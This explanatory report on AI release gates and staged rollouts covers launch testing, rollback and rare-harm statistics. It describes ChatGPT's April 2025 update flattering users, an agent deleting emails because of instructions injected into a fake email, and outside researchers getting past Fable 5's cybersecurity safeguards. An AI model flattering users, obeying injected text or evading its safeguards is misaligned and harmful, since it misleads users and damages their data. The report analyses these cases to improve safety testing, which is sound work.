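In its card, Anthropic describes its safety results as mixed and gives no pass mark for these tests. It says outside testers' findings contribute to launch decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards for dots, and the company's leadership then judged them sufficient. In each case a person or committee weighs the results, so a failed evaluation blocks a launch only if they are willing to let it.

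Outsiders can rarely check whether a company did this work before a release. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that summarizes a model's tests and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release and that the card was "forthcoming". After a card appeared, AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that its lateness and missing results suggested Google hadn't finished testing. He added that Google might instead be withholding results until the model reached all its users. Google DeepMind published Gemini 3 Pro's card in the same month as the model, which at least lets readers compare the results with the product while deciding whether to use it.

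### A worked example: a voice companion

A company that wants to add a lifelike voice to a companion app for adults has some reason to worry that users will become attached to the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024 thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. For OpenAI's study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers then surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that voice mode made no difference to how they fared.

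The team should therefore describe the harm as the companion encouraging a lonely user to withdraw from other people, rather than attribute it to the voice. The company can control what the companion encourages, and the description applies equally to text.

The rule might then forbid the companion to discourage users from ending a conversation or seeing other people, or to claim that a user's absence hurts it. It would still allow the companion to be warm and to say that it enjoyed the conversation.

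The team writes 20 test scenarios. In one, a recently divorced man says he will skip his sister's birthday dinner so that he can keep talking. A second AI model plays the man, and the team runs each scenario ten times, for a total of 200 conversations. A grading model checks every reply in the transcripts. Staff also listen to a sample, because a wounded tone of voice can make someone feel guilty about leaving even when the words are harmless. Another 200 conversations involve users without this kind of problem, such as someone who wants encouragement before a date. In these, the companion fails if it lectures the user about the importance of real friends.

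The company could launch the companion only if it never urges anyone to cut off contact, breaks the rule in a lesser way in at most four of the first 200 conversations, and lectures in at most four of the others. These numbers are a judgement, and the team should write down its reasons for them before anyone sees the results. The company would also name the person who decides borderline cases.

Even if 200 test conversations produce no serious failures, the true rate in conversations like these could still be as high as about 1.5%, or higher if the ten runs of each scenario were very similar. At 1.5%, 10,000 such conversations a day would produce 150 serious failures. Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones, and an hour-long test cannot show whether a user drifts away from friends over a month. The launch condition should therefore include a month's trial with adult volunteers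 who report how much they see other people, and a classifier that can detect the same failures after release. The company can set similar conditions for each later stage of the rollout.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By spring 2025 OpenAI had given GPT-4o five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in under a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), teams tried out many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single new version. The changes for the April update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data.

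OpenAI trained the new version partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those with high scores. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

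A useful signal can make a flattering reply beat an honest one if it is given enough weight. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but it believes that its combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

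OpenAI's review had several parts, each with a reason for missing the problem:

- **Offline evaluations** used fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. They generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide and health. It used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.
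- **Tests for catastrophic risks and red teaming** were for the most advanced models and for risky new product features. An update to the personality of an existing model was neither.
- **Hands-on testing**, which staff called "vibe checks", relied on experienced employees talking to the model. Some of them said it felt slightly off.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The users liked it.

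Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff called the winning candidate HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI later wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers' complaint was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

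OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the test measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well in such a test whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. In the review, only the staff who talked to the model were likely to notice the difference.

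OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review didn't include their work. Testing for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and when one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the early signals for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it used its quickest remedy, changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started returning everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. ChatGPT had 500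 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback did not end the problem, because the earlier version, called GG inside OpenAI and released in late March, was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A company should test an earlier version for the same fault before relying on a rollback to it.

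In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule testers' informal "vibe checks". That criticism is fair, though a company can't cancel every launch because a colleague has a bad feeling about it. OpenAI could have delayed the update and tested the complaint, for example by giving the old and new versions a few hundred bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. This would probably have taken days, and it would have given OpenAI a measurement of the problem the testers had described.

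### What later launches show of the reforms

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as those with hallucination, deception or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review, improve its other evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an "alpha" trial with volunteer users, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

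OpenAI soon added a sycophancy test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI also counted sycophantic replies in early A/B tests and found 69% fewer among free users and 75% fewer among paying users. This fixed a specific weakness of the April review, because the A/B tests now measured sycophancy as well as users' approval. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the test used similar scoring, its good results partly reflect that training, and the A/B figures are better evidence.

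In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced two more tests, one for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and one for conversations about mental health. With GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI made both subjects part of its safety review before launch. In 2026, it required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff could use the model widely. Those evaluations deal with a powerful agent misbehaving inside the company, which is a different danger from a chatbot that flatters its users, but they mean that a model's own behaviour can block deployment, as the risk of malicious use already could.

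OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a full safety report on a routine ChatGPT update in August 2026, so OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to explain smaller updates. The report gives results for teenagers for the first time. It also includes long simulated conversations in which an AI model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies in these conversations fell from 96.7% for the June version of the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a decline OpenAI called statistically significant. The share of unacceptable replies therefore tripled.

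OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate the discrepancy after launch. This decision had some justification. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, the new model still scored better than the May version's 85.2%, and the online experiments measured harmful replies rather than customer satisfaction. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in April 2025.

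Still, the decision is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to block launches based on indirect measurements even when live tests look good. The report doesn't give the number of conversations about self-harm in the online experiments, and an experiment with few of them could easily miss a real decline. It gives no result for sycophancy, the fault that led to the reforms, although OpenAI may still test for it internally. It also doesn't specify a self-harm score that would have stopped the release.

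## How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product with limits and lifts them as the product meets stated conditions. The company might limit who gets the product by admitting only the first thousand customers who ask, only a certain type of user, such as adults or security professionals, or only people in one region, perhaps a country whose language its reviewers speak. It can also limit what the product does by leaving out a feature such as memory, capping usage at half an hour a day, or restricting autonomy, meaning how much an AI agent may do without asking its user.

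The right limit depends on the harm. A daily cap is a sensible precaution against emotional dependence, but it doesn't stop someone from getting instructions for a weapon, which fit into one short conversation. Limits on autonomy matter most for agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt injection may make a chatbot write something misleading, while the same attack on an agent with tools can have irreversible consequences. Requiring an agent to ask before every payment reduces that danger however many users the agent has.

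### Releases that only resemble a staged rollout

An A/B test also reaches only a small share of users, but it is meant to compare two versions. A company can run an A/B test within a rollout stage. The result supports widening the release only if the test measured the harm in question, which the A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not.

Companies also admit people gradually for reasons unrelated to safety, such as creating publicity or keeping servers from being overloaded. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, subscribers got it at no extra cost for two weeks, then were to pay by usage until the company had enough computing capacity to include it again. Anthropic described this as rolling out "in stages", but no safety result would have changed the timetable. Asking what finding would make a company stop admitting people can help distinguish a rollout designed for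 safety from one done for other reasons.

A "beta" label means users should expect faults, but the release may not be limited in any way. Google kept the label on Gmail until 2009, more than two years after opening the service to everyone.

Developers sometimes publish a model's weights in stages too. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. A developer may publish a small model first and larger ones later, which gives people time to study the small one. But each release is permanent, so the developer cannot later restrict access to a model it has published.

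### Gates, stop conditions and rollback

A gate is the condition a rollout must meet before it moves to its next stage. A usable gate specifies a test, a passing score, and who decides whether the product has reached it. "We will expand when we feel confident" is too vague, because nobody could show that the product had failed. The rollout should stay at its current stage until there is evidence that the product has passed. If it expands on a fixed date unless somebody objects, it can expand simply because reviewers were too busy to check the results.

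A stop condition is a finding that makes the company halt or reverse the rollout. It should require less proof than a gate, since an unnecessary day's pause usually does less damage than another day of harm. The plan should also specify the response, which might be to stop admitting new users, switch off one feature, or return everyone to an earlier version.

Engineers usually control the stages with feature switches, which are settings on the company's servers that the product checks before it offers a feature. One common method converts each account's ID into a number from 0 to 99 and turns the feature on for accounts whose number is below 5, or about 5% of them. Raising the limit to 20 adds new people while the first group keeps the feature, so staff can keep monitoring the same users. Lowering it to 0 turns the feature off for everyone without anyone installing an update.

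A company can roll back a release only if it has kept the earlier version working and has enough servers ready to run it. Even then, a rollback can take time, as it did with GPT-4o. A rollback restores only the software, so it can't bring back emails that an agent has deleted. A companion app that returns to its old model may also still hold memories that the faulty one stored. The company has to find and repair these problems separately.

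None of these tools works on published weights. The developer can take down the download page but cannot delete other people's copies, install a fix on them or see what their owners do with them. Filters on the developer's servers do not help either, because the copies do not use those servers. Publishing weights therefore needs much stronger evidence than opening a hosted product to another 5% of its users.

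### A sample plan

Suppose the company with the voice companion has met its launch conditions. A serious failure still means that the companion urges someone to cut off contact with another person, and any other breach of the rule is a lesser one. The company's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Limits | Gate to the next step | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,000 conversations a day; adults in one country; 30 minutes of voice a day; no memory | For four weeks, reviewers read every flagged conversation within a day and find lesser breaches in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 | One serious failure: switch voice off until engineers find the cause |
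| 2 | About 10,000 conversations a day; memory for a random half of users | After eight weeks, users with memory see other people as much as users without it, and lesser breaches stay at or below 1 in 1,000 | Three serious failures in a week: switch voice off. A clear fall in contact with other people: switch memory off |
| 3 | About 100,000 conversations a day; every country whose main language the reviewers speak | For eight weeks, lesser breaches stay at or below 1 in 2,000 in each language | Ten serious failures in a week: return to the previous version. Flagged conversations wait more than two days: admit nobody new |
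| 4 | All adults, about a million conversations a day; still 30 minutes of voice | Before raising the daily cap, a trial in which people with an hour a day fare no worse than people with half an hour | Fifty serious failures in a week: return to the previous version |

The number of reviewers limits the later stages too. At the five-person company's rate of 10,000 conversations a day per reviewer, stage 2 needs one full-time reviewer, stage 3 needs ten and stage 4 would need a hundred. The company should decide before stage 3 ends whether to hire that many, improve the classifier or read only a sample.

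A single serious failure can stop stage 1 because the company is still learning what the product does. The same rule in stage 4 would probably keep the product switched off permanently. The plan instead limits the rate of serious failures and lowers that limit at each stage, from about one in 23,000 conversations in stage 2 to one in 140,000 in stage 4. Because stage 4 has many more conversations, the number of failures that triggers a stop still rises from three a week to fifty, and the company should be willing to defend that number to the family of someone who was harmed. These limits don't establish whether a stage is large enough to reveal such rare failures.

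The half of stage 2 users without the memory feature is a control group. If only the users with the feature withdraw from their friends, the company learns which feature to switch off and can leave the rest of the product running.

### Two early releases at OpenAI

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps during 2019. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse and studied ways to detect machine-written text. But OpenAI could not delay releases by others, and in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model.

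The image generator DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's servers, which made a true staged rollout possible. OpenAI opened it to a few hundred people in April 2022 and was admitting up to 1,000 more each week by May. In July it began inviting a million people from its waitlist, and in late September it dropped the waitlist. OpenAI also released features in stages, and allowed people to upload and edit photographs of real faces only in September. If editing faces had caused trouble, OpenAI could have withdrawn that feature and kept the rest of the product running.

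### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome (originally Claude for Chrome), reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms for a user. Its main danger is prompt injection, which could come from any page or email Claude reads. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read a fake email from an employer containing a request to delete other emails for "mailbox hygiene", and it deleted them without asking the user.

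Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes the first stage of the product's rollout, which began that August with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of the company's more expensive plans. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable letting Claude act in their browser and whose work wasn't safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked websites in high-risk categories such as financial services. By default, Claude asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, but users could choose an experimental autonomous mode in which it asked less often.

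Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, all in autonomous mode. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On four other types of attack specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to humans, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Four types of attack are a narrow basis for confidence. Anthropic said it wanted to broaden its tests and get the rates "much closer to zero" before giving more people access.

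Willison (2025) called the 11.2% success rate of deliberate attacks "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. This objection is convincing against opening the autonomous mode to the public, but less convincing against a pilot with 1,000 informed volunteers, most of whom presumably kept the default confirmations. An ordinary user may also rarely encounter a deliberate attack.

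On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then it had a more resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better classifiers. It had also changed its test to use an automated attacker that combined known techniques and got 100 attempts at each task. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of 1% and says that this is still a meaningful risk. On 18 December the company opened the extension to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans, and let administrators restrict which sites their staff could use it on.

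Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the last stage of the rollout in 2026. Claude could now act without the user approving each action, because a classifier checked every action against the original request. Anthropic had retired its first test after no attacks in it succeeded against its newer models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. On the new test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards running, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

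The new test also showed how much the earlier result had depended on the choice of attacks. On the new test, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7% of attacks. If a gate had required a rate of 1% or less, the model would have passed that November on the old test but failed on the new one. A gate for this kind of risk should therefore require someone to look for new attacks before each stage.

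Widening access can also increase the number of successful attacks even as the success rate falls. If every user meets one attack a year and 11.2% of attacks succeed, 1,000 users suffer 112 successful attacks a year. If the rate falls to 1% but the product now has a million users, they suffer 10,000. Each user is then much safer, but the company has far more victims to help.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

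Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, by type of user. In April 2026 it gave the model only to a group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable tool. The group later grew to several hundred organisations worldwide, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

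Anthropic said that general release would require safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it decided that it had them, and released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. This split let Anthropic widen access to most of the model's abilities while keeping the dangerous ones at the earlier stage of the rollout.

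The safeguards in Fable 5 include classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable 5's replies to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

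Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both products. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

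The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A company can limit a release to certain users only if it can identify them. If it might need to withdraw a feature from one country, minors or unverified accounts, it should find out beforehand whether its systems can identify those users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the recall removed very little danger. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest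 in that conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models is the right one, because the conditions for stopping a rollout should be based on the harm that the product adds.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted its controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a margin of safety. A company can widen or narrow this margin during a rollout, and Anthropic said it would refine the classifiers to reduce false positives.

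### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A staged rollout can thus begin inside the company, which makes sense for a model that might itself take harmful actions.

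Some coverage, including Johnson's, merged the release pause with a separate decision about training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The release pause is the closer example of a release gate that stayed closed because it withholds finished models from the public, whereas the training delay slows the development of a model that doesn't exist yet.

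Amodei's statement, as Johnson quotes it, gives no figure for the standard the classifiers must reach. When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether the classifiers improved or the standard fell. The company could avoid that doubt by publishing the test and the required score during the pause, without revealing the attacks it uses.

### Age as a gate

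Age restrictions apply to each account rather than to the whole product. Adults get the standard version of ChatGPT, and younger users get a more restricted one. This is difficult to enforce because people can lie about their age, and most adults don't want to show identification to a chatbot.

OpenAI therefore uses age prediction, which estimates from account signals and behaviour whether a user is under 18. The company began rolling it out widely in January 2026. The signals include the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI says that deploying the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the system was still under development when it began classifying users.

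A hypothetical example shows why accurately identifying users under 18 is difficult. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It then puts 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teenage version, so a third of that version's users are adults, and leaves ten teenagers in the adult version. If OpenAI adjusted the system to catch 97% of teenagers, but it then wrongly flagged 15% of adults, only three teenagers would get the adult version, but 135 adults would get the teenage version. A company should publish both error rates because a single accuracy figure would hide this tradeoff.

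Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults can also verify their age to avoid prediction, if their account settings offer the option. If they don't verify, an updated prediction may later move their account into the teenage version.

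TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the restricted version and resented having to give more personal details to correct someone else's mistake. Complaints reveal only this kind of error, since a 15-year-old placed in the adult version will probably keep quiet. OpenAI has to search for these teenagers itself, for example by testing the system on accounts whose owners' ages it has verified. Both kinds of error will matter more if OpenAI goes ahead with its planned adult mode.

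On 18 August 2026, OpenAI named the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users there if its system estimates they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. The product has parental controls and encourages real-world relationships, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It also guides students through their schoolwork instead of simply supplying answers, and can remind them about responsible use when they ask for homework help. The headline of Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (2026) names two subjects the product avoids.

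Common Sense Media's adverse test two months later shows that the product can fail, though it doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers encounter such failures. It also points to a weakness in using age as the gate. Even if age prediction worked perfectly, every teenager it identified would be exposed to whatever faults the teenagers' version had. OpenAI therefore needed one gate for the accuracy of age prediction and another for the safety of the replies.

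A chatbot that refuses to discuss a subject and offers no other help can also do harm. A teenager who wants to talk about suicide and is refused may turn to a less careful chatbot. Before releasing a version with this kind of restriction to more users, the company should check that refusals come with an offer to connect the user to a person or a crisis service, and that young users accept it.

### Unequal access and competitive pressure

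Any limit on users lets some people benefit before others. The first users of Claude for Chrome had to pay for an expensive plan. Large organisations could use Mythos to repair their software, but most small firms, which are often worse at defending themselves, could not. Fable 5 sent most biology questions to a weaker model, so legitimate researchers outside the trusted group got less help than those inside it.

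Sometimes unequal access is the purpose of the stage. Defenders get a head start only if attackers get the model later. The first users of a risky product also face its dangers on everyone else's behalf, as the owners of those 1,000 browsers did. But a company can make the selection fairer at modest cost. It could reserve places in a pilot for people on free plans, help small organisations apply, and set a date for reviewing each exclusion. If it restricts a product only because of computing costs, it should say so rather than call the restriction a safety measure.

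A company under competitive pressure may also keep the stages but stop letting them delay a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and the public version, Fable 5, was more restricted than Mythos Preview, so the speed alone doesn't show that the stages were a formality. Still, Anthropic both decided that the safeguards were good enough and stood to profit from the release.

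*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding them from general users until June. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The limited release therefore took up about four months of a lead of roughly eight. Defenders could use those months, but no company can hold back a dangerous ability for long once its rivals are close behind.

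Waiting may hurt a company commercially less than managers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. A one-day price change can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would be ruinous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that visible caution will attract staff and customers, which would push other companies to copy it. Amodei also concedes that staying ahead to set an example speeds up the whole field.

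That voluntary mechanism is weakest when a competitor is about to launch and the company's own model hasn't yet met the conditions for release. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. A company would then lose less by waiting, because its rivals would have to meet the same condition.

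## What a limited release can and cannot detect

A small first stage limits harm because few people use the product, but for the same reason a rare harm may not occur even once. The company can and should calculate which harms a stage will probably miss before it treats a month without incidents as evidence of safety.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, independently of what happens in the others. Each conversation is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is what remains:

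1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a conversation contains a case, is one in a million, a trial of 100,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. A million conversations raise the chance to 63%, and it takes about three million to reach 95%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) approximates this chance as n × p, where n is the number of conversations, which would give 100% for a million conversations. The approximation works for small trials but overstates the chance for larger ones.

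A company that sees no harmful conversations among the 100,000 in its limited release might then open the product to everyone. If one conversation in a million is harmful and the public has 100 million a day, about 100 of those will be harmful.

### What a clean stage rules out

A trial that finds no harm still puts a limit on how common the harm can be. If the harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a trial of n conversations will find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 clean conversations, the harm could still occur in 3 out of every 100,000, or 3,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

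The rule can test the plan for the voice companion. If reviewers find no serious failure in a stage, these are the highest rates that remain plausible:

| Clean stage | Conversations in the stage | Highest plausible rate | Serious failures a day at that rate in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | 1 in 9,300 | About 1 |
| 2 | 560,000 | 1 in 190,000 | About 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.6 million | 1 in 1.9 million | About 0.5 |

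Each stage limits the risk of the next tenfold expansion, though none can show that the companion is safe at full scale. If the company went straight from stage 1 to the million daily conversations of stage 4, it could face more than 100 serious failures a day without warning.

These figures assume that the company notices every case. If its detector catches only half of them, a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations is detected in one in two million, so the trial needs six million conversations instead of three million. If it catches a tenth, the trial needs 30 million. The company can estimate the share its detector catches by running it on conversations already known to be harmful.

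Recognising a new kind of harm usually takes more than one case, because a single odd reply looks like a fluke. In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would spot any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. Allowing for up to ten new types, they calculated that they could reliably detect only types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give 1 in 230,000 for the same sample.

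When a harm depends on the person, conversations with the same user are not independent, so the company should count people instead of conversations. Suppose an AI companion harms one user in 100,000, and a trial's three million conversations come from 30,000 people. The trial has only a 26% chance of including anyone the product would harm. It would need about 300,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

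### Forecasting from near misses

A company can also learn from conversations in which nothing went wrong, provided it can measure how close each one came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this, mostly at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Replies vary at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once.
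2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A higher score means the query is closer to causing a failure.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to the planned size of the release. The worst of n queries should score about as high as only one query in n does, so S = 1/n and the forecast score is −(log n + b)/a. Reversing the conversion in step 2 turns that score back into a probability.

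The first step works because models will sometimes answer many of the requests they usually refuse. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next word, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it generated 10,000 varied replies to each request.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S falls in a straight line as the score rises. They give some reasons to expect this pattern in language models, but the main support for it is that the forecasts often worked.

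In an invented example, the worst 1% of 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the query is ten times rarer. If the scores lie on a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. The test would almost certainly have produced no failure, but someone who sent that worst query 60 times would probably succeed.

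Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any useful answer.

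Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was about 50-fold, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. The average error fell from about 100-fold with 100 test queries to about 20-fold with 1,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by about 250-fold on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a key piece of information, the average error was about 1.5-fold.

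The researchers also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in a release of up to 500,000. That chance could be high even when no single query was very likely to produce a harmful reply, because many small probabilities add up. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make it choose options such as seeking power. These forecasts were more accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions.

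All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the later ones and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues also studied only attackers who don't adapt, and releases at most about a thousand times larger than the test.

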